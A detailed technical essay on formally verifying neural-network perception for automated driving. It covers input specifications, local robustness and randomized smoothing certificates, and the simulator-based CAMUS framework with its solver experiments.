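This addresses the missing property well, but it doesn't supply the missing set of inputs. A proof that the car keeps its distance must cover every output the perception module p might produce in each situation, and those outputs depend on which images the camera might deliver there. If the proof allows any array of pixels, some arrays will cause p to classify the road as empty while a pedestrian stands in front of the car, and the proof will fail. The proof therefore needs a model of which images can occur in each situation. Seshia and colleagues treat modelling the environment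 as a separate challenge. They say that in city traffic it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables, and that a model that is too permissive will produce too many false alarms to be useful.

They still accept that a component specification is useful for testing, and suggest that a "likely specification", which software infers from observed behaviour, might be enough. The 2018 survey adds that proofs about large systems have to proceed module by module, which is difficult without a specification for each module. It also describes constraints on a network's inputs that the same researchers had derived from a system-level requirement, but only as guidance on where to look for counterexamples. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) makes the more practical point that engineers also need component specifications for unit tests and for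 dividing up the work on a large system.

Interviews with practitioners suggest that deriving component requirements from system requirements is also hard in industry. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that there are high-level measures such as safety and traffic comfort, but that precise specifications for every function of an automated driving system are difficult to write. Another described setting requirements for the sensors, then for the data, calibration and labelling, in the hope that these would lead to an accurate model. In this engineer's experience, a small departure from one of these requirements can make the whole system fail instead of making it slightly worse.

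*VERIFAI* (2019) is a toolkit that takes the system-level approach. It analyses a perception network as part of a closed loop, using a requirement on the whole system because the network has none of its own. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that the toolkit relies on sampling, so it can find failures but can't prove that there are none.

### From what engineers mean to what verifiers accept

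Even a requirement that an engineer can state precisely may be hard to give to a verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues examined VNN-LIB, the standard input format of the verification contest, as it stood before the 2026 revision. The format had no way to treat an image as a single object, so a specification had to list every pixel. Local robustness, the property that small changes to one input do not change the network's answer, can be written in one line of mathematics, but it took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a classifier of small images with ten classes. A network with 150,528 inputs would need more than 300,000 lines just to set the upper and lower limits on each input.

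VNN-LIB could also refer to only one network at a time. This is a restriction for perception, because one way to describe the images is with a second network that generates them. The contest's benchmark of this type has the image generator and the distance estimator already joined into a single network.

The more fundamental difficulty is what Cordeiro and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. Engineers think in terms of speeds, distances and switches, but a verifier works with lists of real numbers. A proof about a complete program therefore has three steps:

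- prove a property of the network in terms of those lists of numbers;
- show that this implies a property in terms of the engineer's quantities;
- show that this second property makes the whole program correct.

The middle step requires a precise account of how the engineer's quantities become numbers, and even simple cases cause problems. Suppose an input means "yes" when it is 0 and "no" when it is 1. Listing the two values as alternatives requires much more computation as the number of such inputs grows, so the usual practice is to allow any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which means neither "yes" nor "no".

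Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, automatically translate higher-level specifications into the form that verifiers accept. Both can refer to a dataset directly, and Vehicle also lets the user define the conversion between the engineer's quantities and the network's numbers. For ACAS Xu, that conversion is simple rescaling. For a camera, it would have to turn "a pedestrian 20 metres ahead" into pixels, which depend on clothing, light, weather and optics. A better language lets the developer write this conversion down, but someone still has to work out what it is.

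The researchers who build these tools acknowledge that the tools are far from practical use. *Verification of neural networks*, CEA-List's account of its work on CAISAR, describes the existing benchmarks as biased towards a very specific class of problems, far from what industrial users need.

### Why more labelled data does not fill the gap

Developers do have a large collection of images labelled with the right answers, which resembles a specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes training data as an implicit specification of what a perception module should detect, but not a mathematically precise one. The 2021 white paper also argues that the dataset must count as part of the system's specification, and so must be correct, consistent and complete like any other part.

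A labelled dataset is an incomplete specification. Suppose a network has a single input between 0 and 1, and the dataset has two entries, in which 0.2 is "clear" and 0.8 is "obstacle". A network that switches from "clear" to "obstacle" at 0.3 fits both entries, and so does one that switches at 0.7, but they give different answers at 0.5. Labelling 0.5 settles that point but not the intervals on either side of it, and even a million labels would leave intervals between them. To specify the answers in those intervals, the developer has to add a rule that is not in the data, such as that the answer changes only once.

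Images leave far more space between the labelled points, and a rule is much harder to guess. Two networks can give the same outputs on a hundred million labelled images and different outputs on the next one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues recall a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly automated car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A dataset could contain thousands of white trucks and thousands of bright skies but no white truck against a bright sky.

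More data usually makes the network better, and a larger set of fresh test images tightens the statistical bound on its failure rate. But showing that a dataset is complete requires a description of all the inputs it should contain, and that description is what the specification is missing.

Software can also generate the missing specifications for neural networks. *AutoSpec* (2024) reports better results with automatically generated specifications than with expert-written ones in four domains. Somebody still has to decide whether a generated specification is what the system needs. The engineers behind ACAS Xu got this wrong for φ₂, even though they were working with measurable quantities such as distance and speed.

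### What researchers use instead

Most attempts to prove something about perception replace the missing specification with one of four things. Each gives the verifier a definite set to cover and a source for the right answer:

| Replacement | What the proof covers | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbourhood of a known image | Every image within a fixed distance of one labelled image | The label of that image |
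| A simulator | Every image that the simulator can draw from the scene parameters in S | The scene parameters |
| A learned generator | Every image that the generator can produce for the states and latent variables covered | The state given to the generator |
| An error bound | Every state of the system, with every perception error that the bound allows | The true state |

The neighbourhood requires the least, since any labelled photograph will do, but the proof applies only to near-copies of that photograph. A simulator or a generator covers whole ranges of situations, but the value of the proof depends on how closely its images resemble those of a real camera. An error bound, such as a statement that p's distance estimate is never wrong by more than two metres in clear weather, removes images from the proof entirely. Someone then has to show that the real perception module stays within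 the bound. In the earlier work that Miao and colleagues describe, researchers checked this against data but did not prove it.

The choice also determines whether a proof can cover a system-level requirement such as the minimum safe distance. That requirement concerns the positions of the car and other objects, and how those positions change after each decision. Simulators, generators and error bounds all start from those positions. A neighbourhood of a photograph contains no positions, so a proof about it can't extend to the car's next image.

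## What can be proved about images without a model of the scene?

A labelled photograph is enough to start a proof about a perception network. The verifier checks whether any small change to the photograph could change the network's answer. Nobody has to define a pedestrian or describe a street. Most research on verifying image networks uses this approach.

### Small changes to one photograph

A network f is *locally robust* at an image x₀, with radius ε, if

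f(x′) = f(x₀) for every image x′ within distance ε of x₀.

The distance between two images is usually measured as the largest change to any single colour value. Cameras record these values on a scale from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive them divided by 255. A radius of 2/255 therefore lets each value move up or down independently by up to two levels, a change nobody would notice. A radius of 8/255 is about 3% of the scale, and the changes can look like faint grain. Even the smaller radius allows 5³⁰⁷² versions of a 32 × 32 colour picture. An attacker can often find one that an ordinary network gets wrong.

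These sets still leave out common changes. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, the values along the edge between a dark coat and a bright wall may change by 100 levels or more, which puts the shifted picture far outside the set.

Recent results come from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and TinyImageNet with 200. Their training penalises both the errors that an attack finds and the worst error that interval bounds allow. The last column below gives the *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust:

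| Dataset and radius | Correct on unaltered images | Still correct under attack | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy. A network of the same design, trained only against attacks, classified 88.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 72.4% under attack at 2/255, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

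Another approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose a two-class network answers according to the sign of a score, and the score changes by at most K per unit of distance. K is a *Lipschitz constant*. With a score of 0.6 and K = 1, the answer can't change within a distance of 0.6, and the verifier can establish this without a search. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is usually far too large to be useful, so designers build layers whose constant is exactly 1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such network, SortNet, reaches 40.4%, which is higher than the result in the table.

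In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to 2 billion parameters and to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measure the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their colour values. A radius of 1 allows a single colour value to go from 0 to 255, or every value in a 224 × 224 picture to change by about two-thirds of a level. The network classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1. A version trained for a radius of 36/255 reaches 57.0% and 41.2% respectively.

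### Why the guarantee cannot hold everywhere

A developer would prefer the same guarantee for every pair of nearby images. No useful network can have this global robustness, because its output must change somewhere along the chain of small steps from a pedestrian to an empty road. The violations occur at the decision boundary, where the output changes. Suppose a network with one input outputs "clear" below 0.5 and "obstacle" above it, and ε is 0.03. The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 are within ε of each other but produce different outputs, which violates the requirement. Moving the threshold would cause the same violation at its new position.

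Girard-Satabin and colleagues call the global property intractable to verify, but a faster verifier would not help with a property that is false.

Researchers have therefore weakened the property. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer, "cannot certify". If the network in the example gives this answer between 0.48 and 0.52, two inputs with different definite answers are always more than 0.03 apart. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) relaxes the requirement near decision boundaries. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) requires that if two inputs differ by at most ε, their scores differ by at most a second tolerance, δ. A useful network can satisfy this because scores can change gradually. The verifier has to analyse two runs of the network together, which makes the problem much larger.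 For images, the property also covers every pixel array in a rectangular set, including the static that no camera would record.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee by adding noise deliberately. It takes an ordinary classifier f, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, and runs f on many noisy copies. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, smoothed classifier g. If f gives answer A on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and p_A is more than one half, then g answers A for every image within a distance of

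R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose f outputs A on the image's side of a flat boundary, at distance d from the image, and another label beyond it. A share Φ(d/σ) of the noisy copies falls on A's side. This share is p_A, so d = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the image moves a distance d towards the boundary, half of the copies fall on each side and A loses its majority. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that A cannot lose its majority after a smaller move under any other arrangement with the same p_A.

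Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the guarantee is statistical. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a standard formula to 10,000 noisy copies of each image to get a lower limit on p_A, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the limit is too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is only 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 the method can't certify a radius above 1.60. Using 100,000 copies raises the maximum radius to 1.91.

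The risk of 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the random sample was misleading. If it was not, the guarantee covers every change to the image within the radius, including one that an attacker has chosen carefully. This is much stronger than testing 10,000 random changes and finding no failure.

The guarantee applies to g, not f, so the deployed system has to run f many times on each image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 copies each, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 GPU-seconds per image. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, but a car that processes several frames a second has little time to run even those.

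In return, smoothing works with networks far too large for other verifiers, because it never analyses their layers. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) applies it to a noise-removing network with 552 million parameters followed by a classifier with 87 million.

On ImageNet, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, with σ = 0.5. This is well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reach at the smaller radius of 1, although their guarantee is deterministic, not statistical. Some caution is due, because the paper also reports 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. By the formula, that would need Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 8, which no feasible number of samples could establish, so the figure either rests on some other argument or is a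 mistake.

### Rotation, brightness and blur

When a camera tilts or the light fades, thousands of pixels change together, so changing each pixel independently is a poor model of what happens to the image. A verifier can represent these changes by using the amount of change θ, such as an angle, as the input. The set then contains only the images x′ = T(x₀, θ), where T is the transformation.

Noémie Cohen (2023), in *PhD lightning talk*, gives an example from a project with Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. A network estimates an aircraft's roll from a picture of the runway, and the property should cover every roll angle from 0° to 10°. Only one number varies in this property, but if 100,000 pixels may each take any colour, there are 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

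Roll is convenient because it rotates the image in its own plane, so one photograph determines the image at every other roll angle, except at the corners, where new scenery appears. Most other changes of camera position reveal things that were hidden, so they require a three-dimensional model of the scene. Even for roll, each new pixel is a blend of several old ones, in proportions that change with the angle. The verifier has to bound each pixel's value with simpler functions of the angle and split the range of angles into short intervals, which is practical when there is only one parameter.

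Brightness is easier because adding the same amount to every pixel value moves the image along a straight line. Raising the contrast by multiplying every value by 1 + c does the same. Blurring also does if the parameter is the share t of a blurred copy mixed into the original, (1 − t)x₀ + t·blur(x₀).

Luo and Liu verify brightness changes by covering every weighted average of the original photograph, a darker copy and a brighter copy. These averages miss a few of the real changes in pixels that are almost white, because those pixels reach 255 and stop changing before the others have finished brightening. The ranges are also tiny, at most two levels of brightness and 1% of contrast, and a cloud passing in front of the sun changes a picture far more. Every image in the brightness set is already within the 2/255 neighbourhood.

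### Boxes, pixels and landmarks

An object detector outputs the corners of a box, which can move slightly without harm, so the property needs a tolerance. The standard measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 pixels and a verifier can show that each edge of the predicted box is at most one pixel off. The worst case is an 8 × 8 box inside the true one, with an IoU of 64/100. This proves that the network meets a requirement of 0.5, but not that it meets one of 0.7.

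*LipSSD* (2026) describes work that bounds the worst-case IoU in this way for detectors that report a single object. It also describes a smoothing method that takes the median of each box coordinate over many noisy copies of the image, which is hard to use when detection has to be fast.

Most detectors propose many boxes at once. The 2025 verification contest included a reduced version of YOLO, a widely used detector, that proposes 845 boxes for a 52 × 52 image. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the property holds if at least one box still finds the original object with enough confidence. This rules out missed objects but not false alarms, so a network that reported every kind of object everywhere would pass.

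Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) computes how many pixels of a given class an attack of limited size could change. If a pedestrian fills 400 pixels and at most 20 of them can change, an attack can make the network miss at most 5% of the pedestrian. For a driving system, this is more useful than knowing that some pixel might change.

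Luo and Liu derive the tolerance for their network's errors from the accuracy the task requires. The network has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters, and it locates 23 landmarks on a parked aircraft in a 64 × 64 image. A second program then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera from these landmarks. The requirement limits the error in that result, for example to 10° around each axis, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. Luo and Liu use a linear approximation to convert this requirement into a joint limit on all the landmark errors.

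The joint limit matters because errors can cancel. Suppose the calculation is accurate enough whenever the errors of two landmarks sum to between −1 and 1 pixel. Errors of 3 and −3 pixels are then acceptable. A verifier that checks each landmark separately must set a limit for each, such as one pixel for the first and zero for the second, so it rejects many harmless cases.

The table shows results for photographs that Luo and Liu altered by adding people or vehicles, or by changing the brightness or contrast. They scaled the distance limits together with the angle. The totals include only photographs on which the network met the tolerance before any change.

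| Change | Angle limit | Passed 100 random tests | Proved jointly | Proved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object beside the aircraft | 10° | 200 of 200 | 199 | 95 |
| One object beside the aircraft | 5° | 198 of 198 | 196 | 0 |
| One object beside the aircraft | 2° | 190 of 190 | 136 | 0 |
| One object beside the aircraft | 1° | 86 of 97 | 10 | 0 |
| Four variants, each with an object covering part of the aircraft | 10° | 126 of 126 | 65 | 39 |
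| Brightness, up to 2 levels | 10° | 200 of 200 | 198 | 109 |
| Brightness, up to 2 levels | 1° | 86 of 97 | 7 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 1% | 1° | 82 of 97 | 8 | 0 |

The joint method is clearly better, but at 1° it proves only about a tenth of the cases. Luo and Liu attribute the gap between proofs and tests to loose bounds on the network's outputs.

The sets of images are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. For one added person, the set contains the photograph without the person, the photograph with the person, and every blend of the two. The verifier therefore covers that person at every level of transparency in one exact spot, but not the same person standing half a metre to the left.

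### The next image

Suppose a developer proves that a network is robust at 8/255 around each of 1,000 test images. The next camera image will almost certainly be outside all 1,000 verified sets, so the proofs guarantee nothing about it. They do provide the same kind of statistical evidence as ordinary testing. If the 1,000 images were a random sample from real use and all passed, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of such images would fail the same check.

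*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that designers would ideally understand a network's robustness in all "relevant" neighbourhoods. Identifying those neighbourhoods would require a description of realistic images, which nobody has.

A system could instead check each new image as it arrives. With Lipschitz bounds, this takes little computation because the developer can compute them once and reuse them for every image. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a formally verified program for this check. The check can show that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is right. If the network classifies an image of a pedestrian as "empty road", a valid certificate means that it makes the same mistake on every image the certificate covers. Developers can catch such mistakes on test images by comparing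 the answers with human labels, but a wrong label can lead them to certify a wrong answer as correct.

A larger set of images isn't always better, because it can include images that should be classified differently. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to changing a limited number of pixels to any value. If the limit is 20 pixels and a distant pedestrian fills only 15, the set includes the same street without the pedestrian. A network that is robust on this set must also classify the empty street as "pedestrian".

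### The case for local proofs

One argument for checking local robustness is that it exposes fragile networks that look good on ordinary tests, and that it needs only the network and some photographs, not a simulator. For example, Melis and colleagues trained a network to imitate a robust one, using only unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The copy classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79.0% for the original. Under attack at 8/255, the copy's accuracy fell to 0.5%, while the original's fell to 42.5%.

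Exposing the copy did not require a proof either, because an attack was enough. A proof helps with the networks that survive, because a stronger attack might still break them. In the first row of the results table, 68.4% of images survived the attack and the verifier proved the network robust on 65.1%, so at most 3.3% remain in doubt. For the network trained only against attacks, 72.4% survived, and nearly all of those remain in doubt. Choosing the provable network instead lowers ordinary accuracy by 9.5 percentage points.

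The assurance is most useful against an attacker who can alter the pixels slightly, although *Position* (2025) argues that even then certified robustness does not yet amount to security. It helps much less with weather, because fog changes a sunny photograph of a street by far more than the small pixel changes the assurance covers.

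## How does a simulator supply the missing specification?

A simulator generates an image from a description of the street, whereas local robustness starts from an existing photograph. Car makers already use simulators such as CARLA to produce training images and to test dangerous situations that they can't stage on a road. CAMUS (*Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators*) makes the simulator part of the statement that the verifier has to prove.

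### From images to scenes

Without a simulator, the specification was stuck at "for all x in ?, ?(f(x))". Girard-Satabin and colleagues replace the image x with g(s), the image that the simulator draws from the scene parameters s. The statement becomes

for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))),

where Φ is the property that the network's answer must satisfy.

This fills both gaps. The inputs are now all the images that g can render from scenes in S, and a developer can define S by giving a range for each parameter. Φ can also refer to s, which includes the pedestrians' positions, so "the network finds every pedestrian" has a precise meaning.

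Suppose a very simple simulator has three parameters: the distance d to one pedestrian, from 5 to 50 metres; the pedestrian's sideways position, from −3 to 3 metres; and the brightness of the sky, from 0 to 1. S is then as easy to write down as the input ranges for ACAS Xu. If the car must brake whenever the pedestrian is within 10.5 metres, the complete specification is

for all s in S, if d ≤ 10.5, then f(g(s)) = "brake".

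Pixels appear only inside g, so the verifier has to cover three input values instead of 150,528. The function it analyses is longer, however, because it consists of the simulator followed by the network. A realistic simulator also has far more than three parameters, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect thousands or even millions.

The specification avoids the circularity because it maps scenes to images, and programmers know how to compute that mapping. The network is there to solve the reverse problem of recovering the scene from the image.

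"Pedestrian" now means whatever g draws when a parameter specifies one. If the simulator has twelve figures of walking adults and no wheelchair user, the proof covers only those figures. Someone still had to define a pedestrian, but the definition is now in the simulator's code and figures, where engineers can inspect it and add what is missing.

A simulator also makes a failed proof easier to interpret. The counterexample is a scene, such as a white truck 40 metres ahead under a bright sky, rather than the photograph with faint grain that refutes local robustness. Engineers can decide whether the scene belongs to the operational design domain. Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest adding such scenes to the training data and dividing S into "safe" regions, where the verifier has proved that perception is correct, and "unsafe" regions, where it may fail.

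The formula assumes that the same s always gives the same image, but many simulators add random sensor noise. The developer can treat the noise n as an extra parameter and prove the property for every g(s, n). This works if the noise has a limit. Normally distributed noise has no limit, so the right value of n could turn any street scene into any array of pixels, and the specification would cover static again. The developer then has to cut the noise off at some level or accept a statement about probabilities. CAMUS leaves random processes to future work.

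### What the perception module has to recover

The formula applies to the whole network f, but dividing f into a perception module p and a reasoning module r gives a more general property for p. The parameters s are the truth about the scene, so the strictest requirement is that p recovers all of them:

for all s in S, p(g(s)) = s.

A network that estimates distances will almost never be exactly right, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues allow an error of up to e:

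for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ e.

The double bars stand for a measure of the difference between two lists of parameters. The developer has to choose this measure, which includes deciding how many metres of position error count as much as one missed pedestrian.

Some choices of S make the requirement impossible to meet. Suppose two scenes s₁ and s₂ produce the same image. The perception module gives the same answer for both, and that answer must be within e of each scene, so the scenes can't differ by more than 2e. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that with a tolerance, different scenes may share an image, but this is true only if the scenes are that close. If a van completely hides a pedestrian, the pedestrian could be anywhere behind it, and no network can tell where from the image.

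The usual way out is to require only the parameters that matter for driving. Let q(s) be the list of these, for example the number and positions of all visible pedestrians. The requirement becomes

for all s in S, ‖q(s) − p(g(s))‖ ≤ e.

The proof still covers every shop front and every pattern of clouds in S. The network has to locate the pedestrians correctly against all of these backgrounds, but it doesn't have to report the clouds. Because q(s) leaves out hidden pedestrians, the reasoning module has to allow for them, for instance by slowing the car beside parked vans.

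Requiring only the relevant parameters also lets several simulators share one perception module. One simulator might describe rain with a single number and another with droplet size and wind, so their sets S₁ and S₂ have different parameters. Both must contain the pedestrians' positions, however, because neither could draw the pedestrians otherwise. The developer writes a function for each simulator, q₁ and q₂, that picks out the shared quantities, and proves two statements about the same p:

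for all s in S₁, ‖q₁(s) − p(g₁(s))‖ ≤ e;

for all s in S₂, ‖q₂(s) − p(g₂(s))‖ ≤ e.

Together, the two proofs cover only the images that the two simulators can produce. The second proof is still useful, because a network that recognises pedestrians by a quirk in how the first simulator draws shoes will probably fail verification on the second.

### Joining perception to reasoning

Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that perception need not be exact if the reasoning module can deal with small errors. Spelling out the argument shows what a developer has to prove about r:

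1. Perception: for every s in S, the estimate p(g(s)) is within e of the truth q(s).
2. Reasoning: for every s in S, and for every estimate z within e of q(s), the decision r(z) is safe in scene s.
3. Take any scene s in S and let z = p(g(s)). By statement 1, z is within e of q(s), so by statement 2, r(z) is safe. Since r(z) = r(p(g(s))) = f(g(s)), the whole network decides safely in every scene in S.

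The variables in statement 2 are distances and speeds, as in ACAS Xu, rather than images, so the methods that work for ACAS Xu apply directly. Proving that r decides safely when given the true values would not be enough, because the estimate may be off by e. However, statement 2 also covers wrong estimates that p never produces, so the argument can fail for a safe system.

For example, suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a person standing in the road. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs

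v²/(2a) = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. Every 0.05 seconds, p estimates the distance from a new image and r decides whether to brake. The car covers 0.5 metres between decisions. The rule in r is to brake when the estimate is 12 metres or less.

The largest tolerable error depends on when the car must brake. If the car doesn't brake at one decision, its next chance comes 0.5 metres later, when it must still have more than 10 metres left. It must therefore brake whenever the true distance is 10.5 metres or less. At 10.5 metres, the estimate could be as high as 10.5 + e. Since r brakes only when the estimate is at most 12 metres, e can be at most 1.5 metres.

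With an error of 1.6 metres, a person 10.45 metres away could appear to be 12.05 metres away. The car would then start braking only when the person was 9.95 metres away, which is 5 centimetres less than it needs to stop.

For a threshold T and a time Δt between decisions, the same reasoning gives

e ≤ T − v²/(2a) − vΔt.

The result is very sensitive to speed. At 10.5 m/s the stopping distance is 11.025 metres and the car covers 0.525 metres between decisions, which leaves a tolerance of only 0.45 metres. At 11 m/s the car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so the rule can fail even with perfect perception. Therefore, either a proof for this car has to include a speed limit, or r needs a threshold that rises with speed.

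The calculation also assumes that the person stands still and is visible from far enough away, that the brakes act immediately at full force, and that the car keeps braking once it has started. A delay of 0.1 seconds between taking the picture and applying the brakes would use up another metre and reduce the tolerance to 0.5 metres. The perception property concerns one image at a time, so the argument relies on physics for how the car moves between images.

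Only overestimates are dangerous here. A network that always reported a distance of zero would never cause a collision, but the car would never move. A limit on errors in both directions rules this network out, and with e = 1.5 it also guarantees that the car never brakes for someone more than 13.5 metres away. The limit is stricter than it needs to be because it allows only 1.5 metres of error at every distance, even though misjudging the distance to a person 60 metres away by 5 metres would do no harm.

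### What the experiment proved

Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried the framework on their toy problem of black-and-white grids, in which the network must raise an alert exactly when the lower half contains a white pixel. Their simulator is a short Python script that places one-pixel obstacles on an N × N grid. The network's first hidden layer has half as many units as there are pixels, and its second has a quarter as many, so for N = 7 it has 49 inputs and about 36 hidden units. They trained it on 500 images, except for N = 3, where they used 461.

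The tool ONNX2SMT translates the trained network for general-purpose SMT solvers. It reads a network in ONNX, a file format that most machine-learning software can produce, and rewrites it as equations in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of these solvers. SMT-LIB has no built-in type for tensors, the tables of numbers that networks work with, so the tool creates a separate variable for every entry. It writes each weight as an exact fraction, such as −5585077/33554432. The user then adds the specification by hand.

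The solver searches for a violation, here an image with at least one white pixel in the lower half for which the network nevertheless gives "no obstacle" the higher score. If no such image exists, the network never misses an obstacle. Each solver had an hour:

| Image size | z3 | CVC4 | YICES | COLIBRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timeout | unknown |
| 5 × 5 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timeout | timeout |
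| 7 × 7 | 434 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

These results appeared in the version for ECAI 2020, a European conference on artificial intelligence. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had described the experiment in the November 2019 version and promised to report the results later.

The times rise steeply, with z3 taking 14 times as long for 49 pixels as for 25. This reflects the limits of general-purpose solvers more than those of verification as a whole. Three years earlier, Reluplex had proved properties of networks with 300 hidden units because its designers built it to handle ReLU units.

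The experiment was meant to check two properties: that the network never misses an obstacle and that it never raises a false alarm. The paper reports results only for missed obstacles, so a network that raised an alert for every image would pass the published test. The trained networks are unlikely to behave like that, but the paper's claim that the network is "proven always correct" goes further than its results.

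It is also unclear how many images the proof covers. The paper gives the total number of possible images for N = 7 as 19,650. This is exactly the number of 7 × 7 grids with at most three white pixels:

1 + 49 + 1,176 + 18,424 = 19,650.

A laptop could run such a small network on all of them in about a second, so a solver that takes seven minutes would be unnecessary. However, the published part of the solver file requires only that each pixel be 0 or 1. That allows 2⁴⁹ images, about 563 trillion, and checking them at a million a second would take almost 18 years.

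The totals for the other sizes don't settle the matter:

| Image size | Total given in the paper | At most three white pixels | All black and white images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 130 | 512 |
| 5 × 5 | 2,672 | 2,626 | 33,554,432 |
| 7 × 7 | 19,650 | 19,650 | about 563 trillion |

The total for 3 × 3 counts every image, while the total for 7 × 7 counts only those with up to three obstacles. The total for 5 × 5 matches neither count, though it could be a misprint of 2,626. The main text supports counting every image, since it states that allowing two values per pixel is enough to describe the simulated images, which agrees with the solver file. Most likely, the Python script drew up to three obstacles on the larger grids, while the solver considered every black and white image. If so, the proof is stronger than the totals suggest, because it covers everything the script could draw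 and much more. However, the printed file leaves out some lines, which could include a limit on the number of obstacles.

For 3 × 3 images, the training and test sets together contain all 512 possible ones, so running the network on them would have proved the same thing.

On the more likely reading, the statement that z3 proved doesn't involve a simulator, since it contains no scene parameters and no g. It specifies the property in terms of pixels, which is possible here only because an obstacle is defined as a white pixel. The experiment therefore shows that the translation works and that a solver can prove a property for every image on a very small grid. It doesn't test the new idea in CAMUS, which is to prove a property through the simulator.

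Encoding this simulator would have been easy. With three obstacles in rows r₁, r₂, r₃ and columns c₁, c₂, c₃, the rule for the pixel in row i and column j is

xᵢⱼ = 1 if (r₁, c₁), (r₂, c₂) or (r₃, c₃) equals (i, j), and 0 otherwise.

The file would need 49 of these rules, one for each pixel. A realistic simulator also has to work out perspective, shadows and which objects hide others. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call the precise description of the simulator "a key problem" and leave it for later. They point out that the solver needs enough detail about how the simulator works to simplify the problem, and suggest developing a language for describing scenes and simulators. In *Trusted AI* (2020), CEA List announced that it had tested the approach on a scaled-down simulator and that the next stage would be a full-scale system.

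### From CAMUS to CAISAR

Girard-Satabin's doctoral thesis, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques* (2021), identifies three obstacles to verifying neural networks: the inputs have no formal specification, the number of cases explodes, and there is no common way to represent networks. CAMUS addresses the missing specification, and the thesis presents a method called DISCO and a prototype platform called ISAIEH for the other two obstacles.

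ISAIEH does the same job as ONNX2SMT but can also produce linear programs, so more kinds of solver can work on the same network. In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) used ISAIEH as the platform for their method of dividing a problem into linear pieces.

DISCO goes through a network's ReLU units one at a time. For each unit, a solver checks whether the unit's input can be positive and whether it can be negative, given the signs already chosen for earlier units. If only one sign is possible, DISCO records it. If both are possible, DISCO copies the problem and continues with one sign in each copy. After the last unit, each copy describes a region of inputs in which the network is a single linear formula. A solver can then check the regions in parallel.

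Branch and bound also splits on the signs of units, but it stops splitting as soon as a bound proves the property. DISCO lists every region before it considers any property, so it can't skip the easy regions, but it can reuse the list for other properties of the same network.

On the 5 × 5 obstacle problem, DISCO reduced the total time from 132 seconds to under 25. On the 7 × 7 problem, the solver took 1,406 seconds with DISCO and had not finished after 10,000 seconds without it. Finding the regions took only 15 of the 1,406 seconds, so the network must use a tiny fraction of the roughly 69 billion sign combinations that 36 units allow.

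The gain is hard to judge, because z3 had needed only 434 seconds for a 7 × 7 network in the earlier paper and the two experiments are not directly comparable. The later one set out to check false alarms as well as missed obstacles, but its tables again list running times and not whether the properties held. DISCO was also much slower on many of the small networks that Girard-Satabin and colleagues had trained to multiply numbers. One with seven inputs took 244 seconds with DISCO and 0.05 seconds without it.

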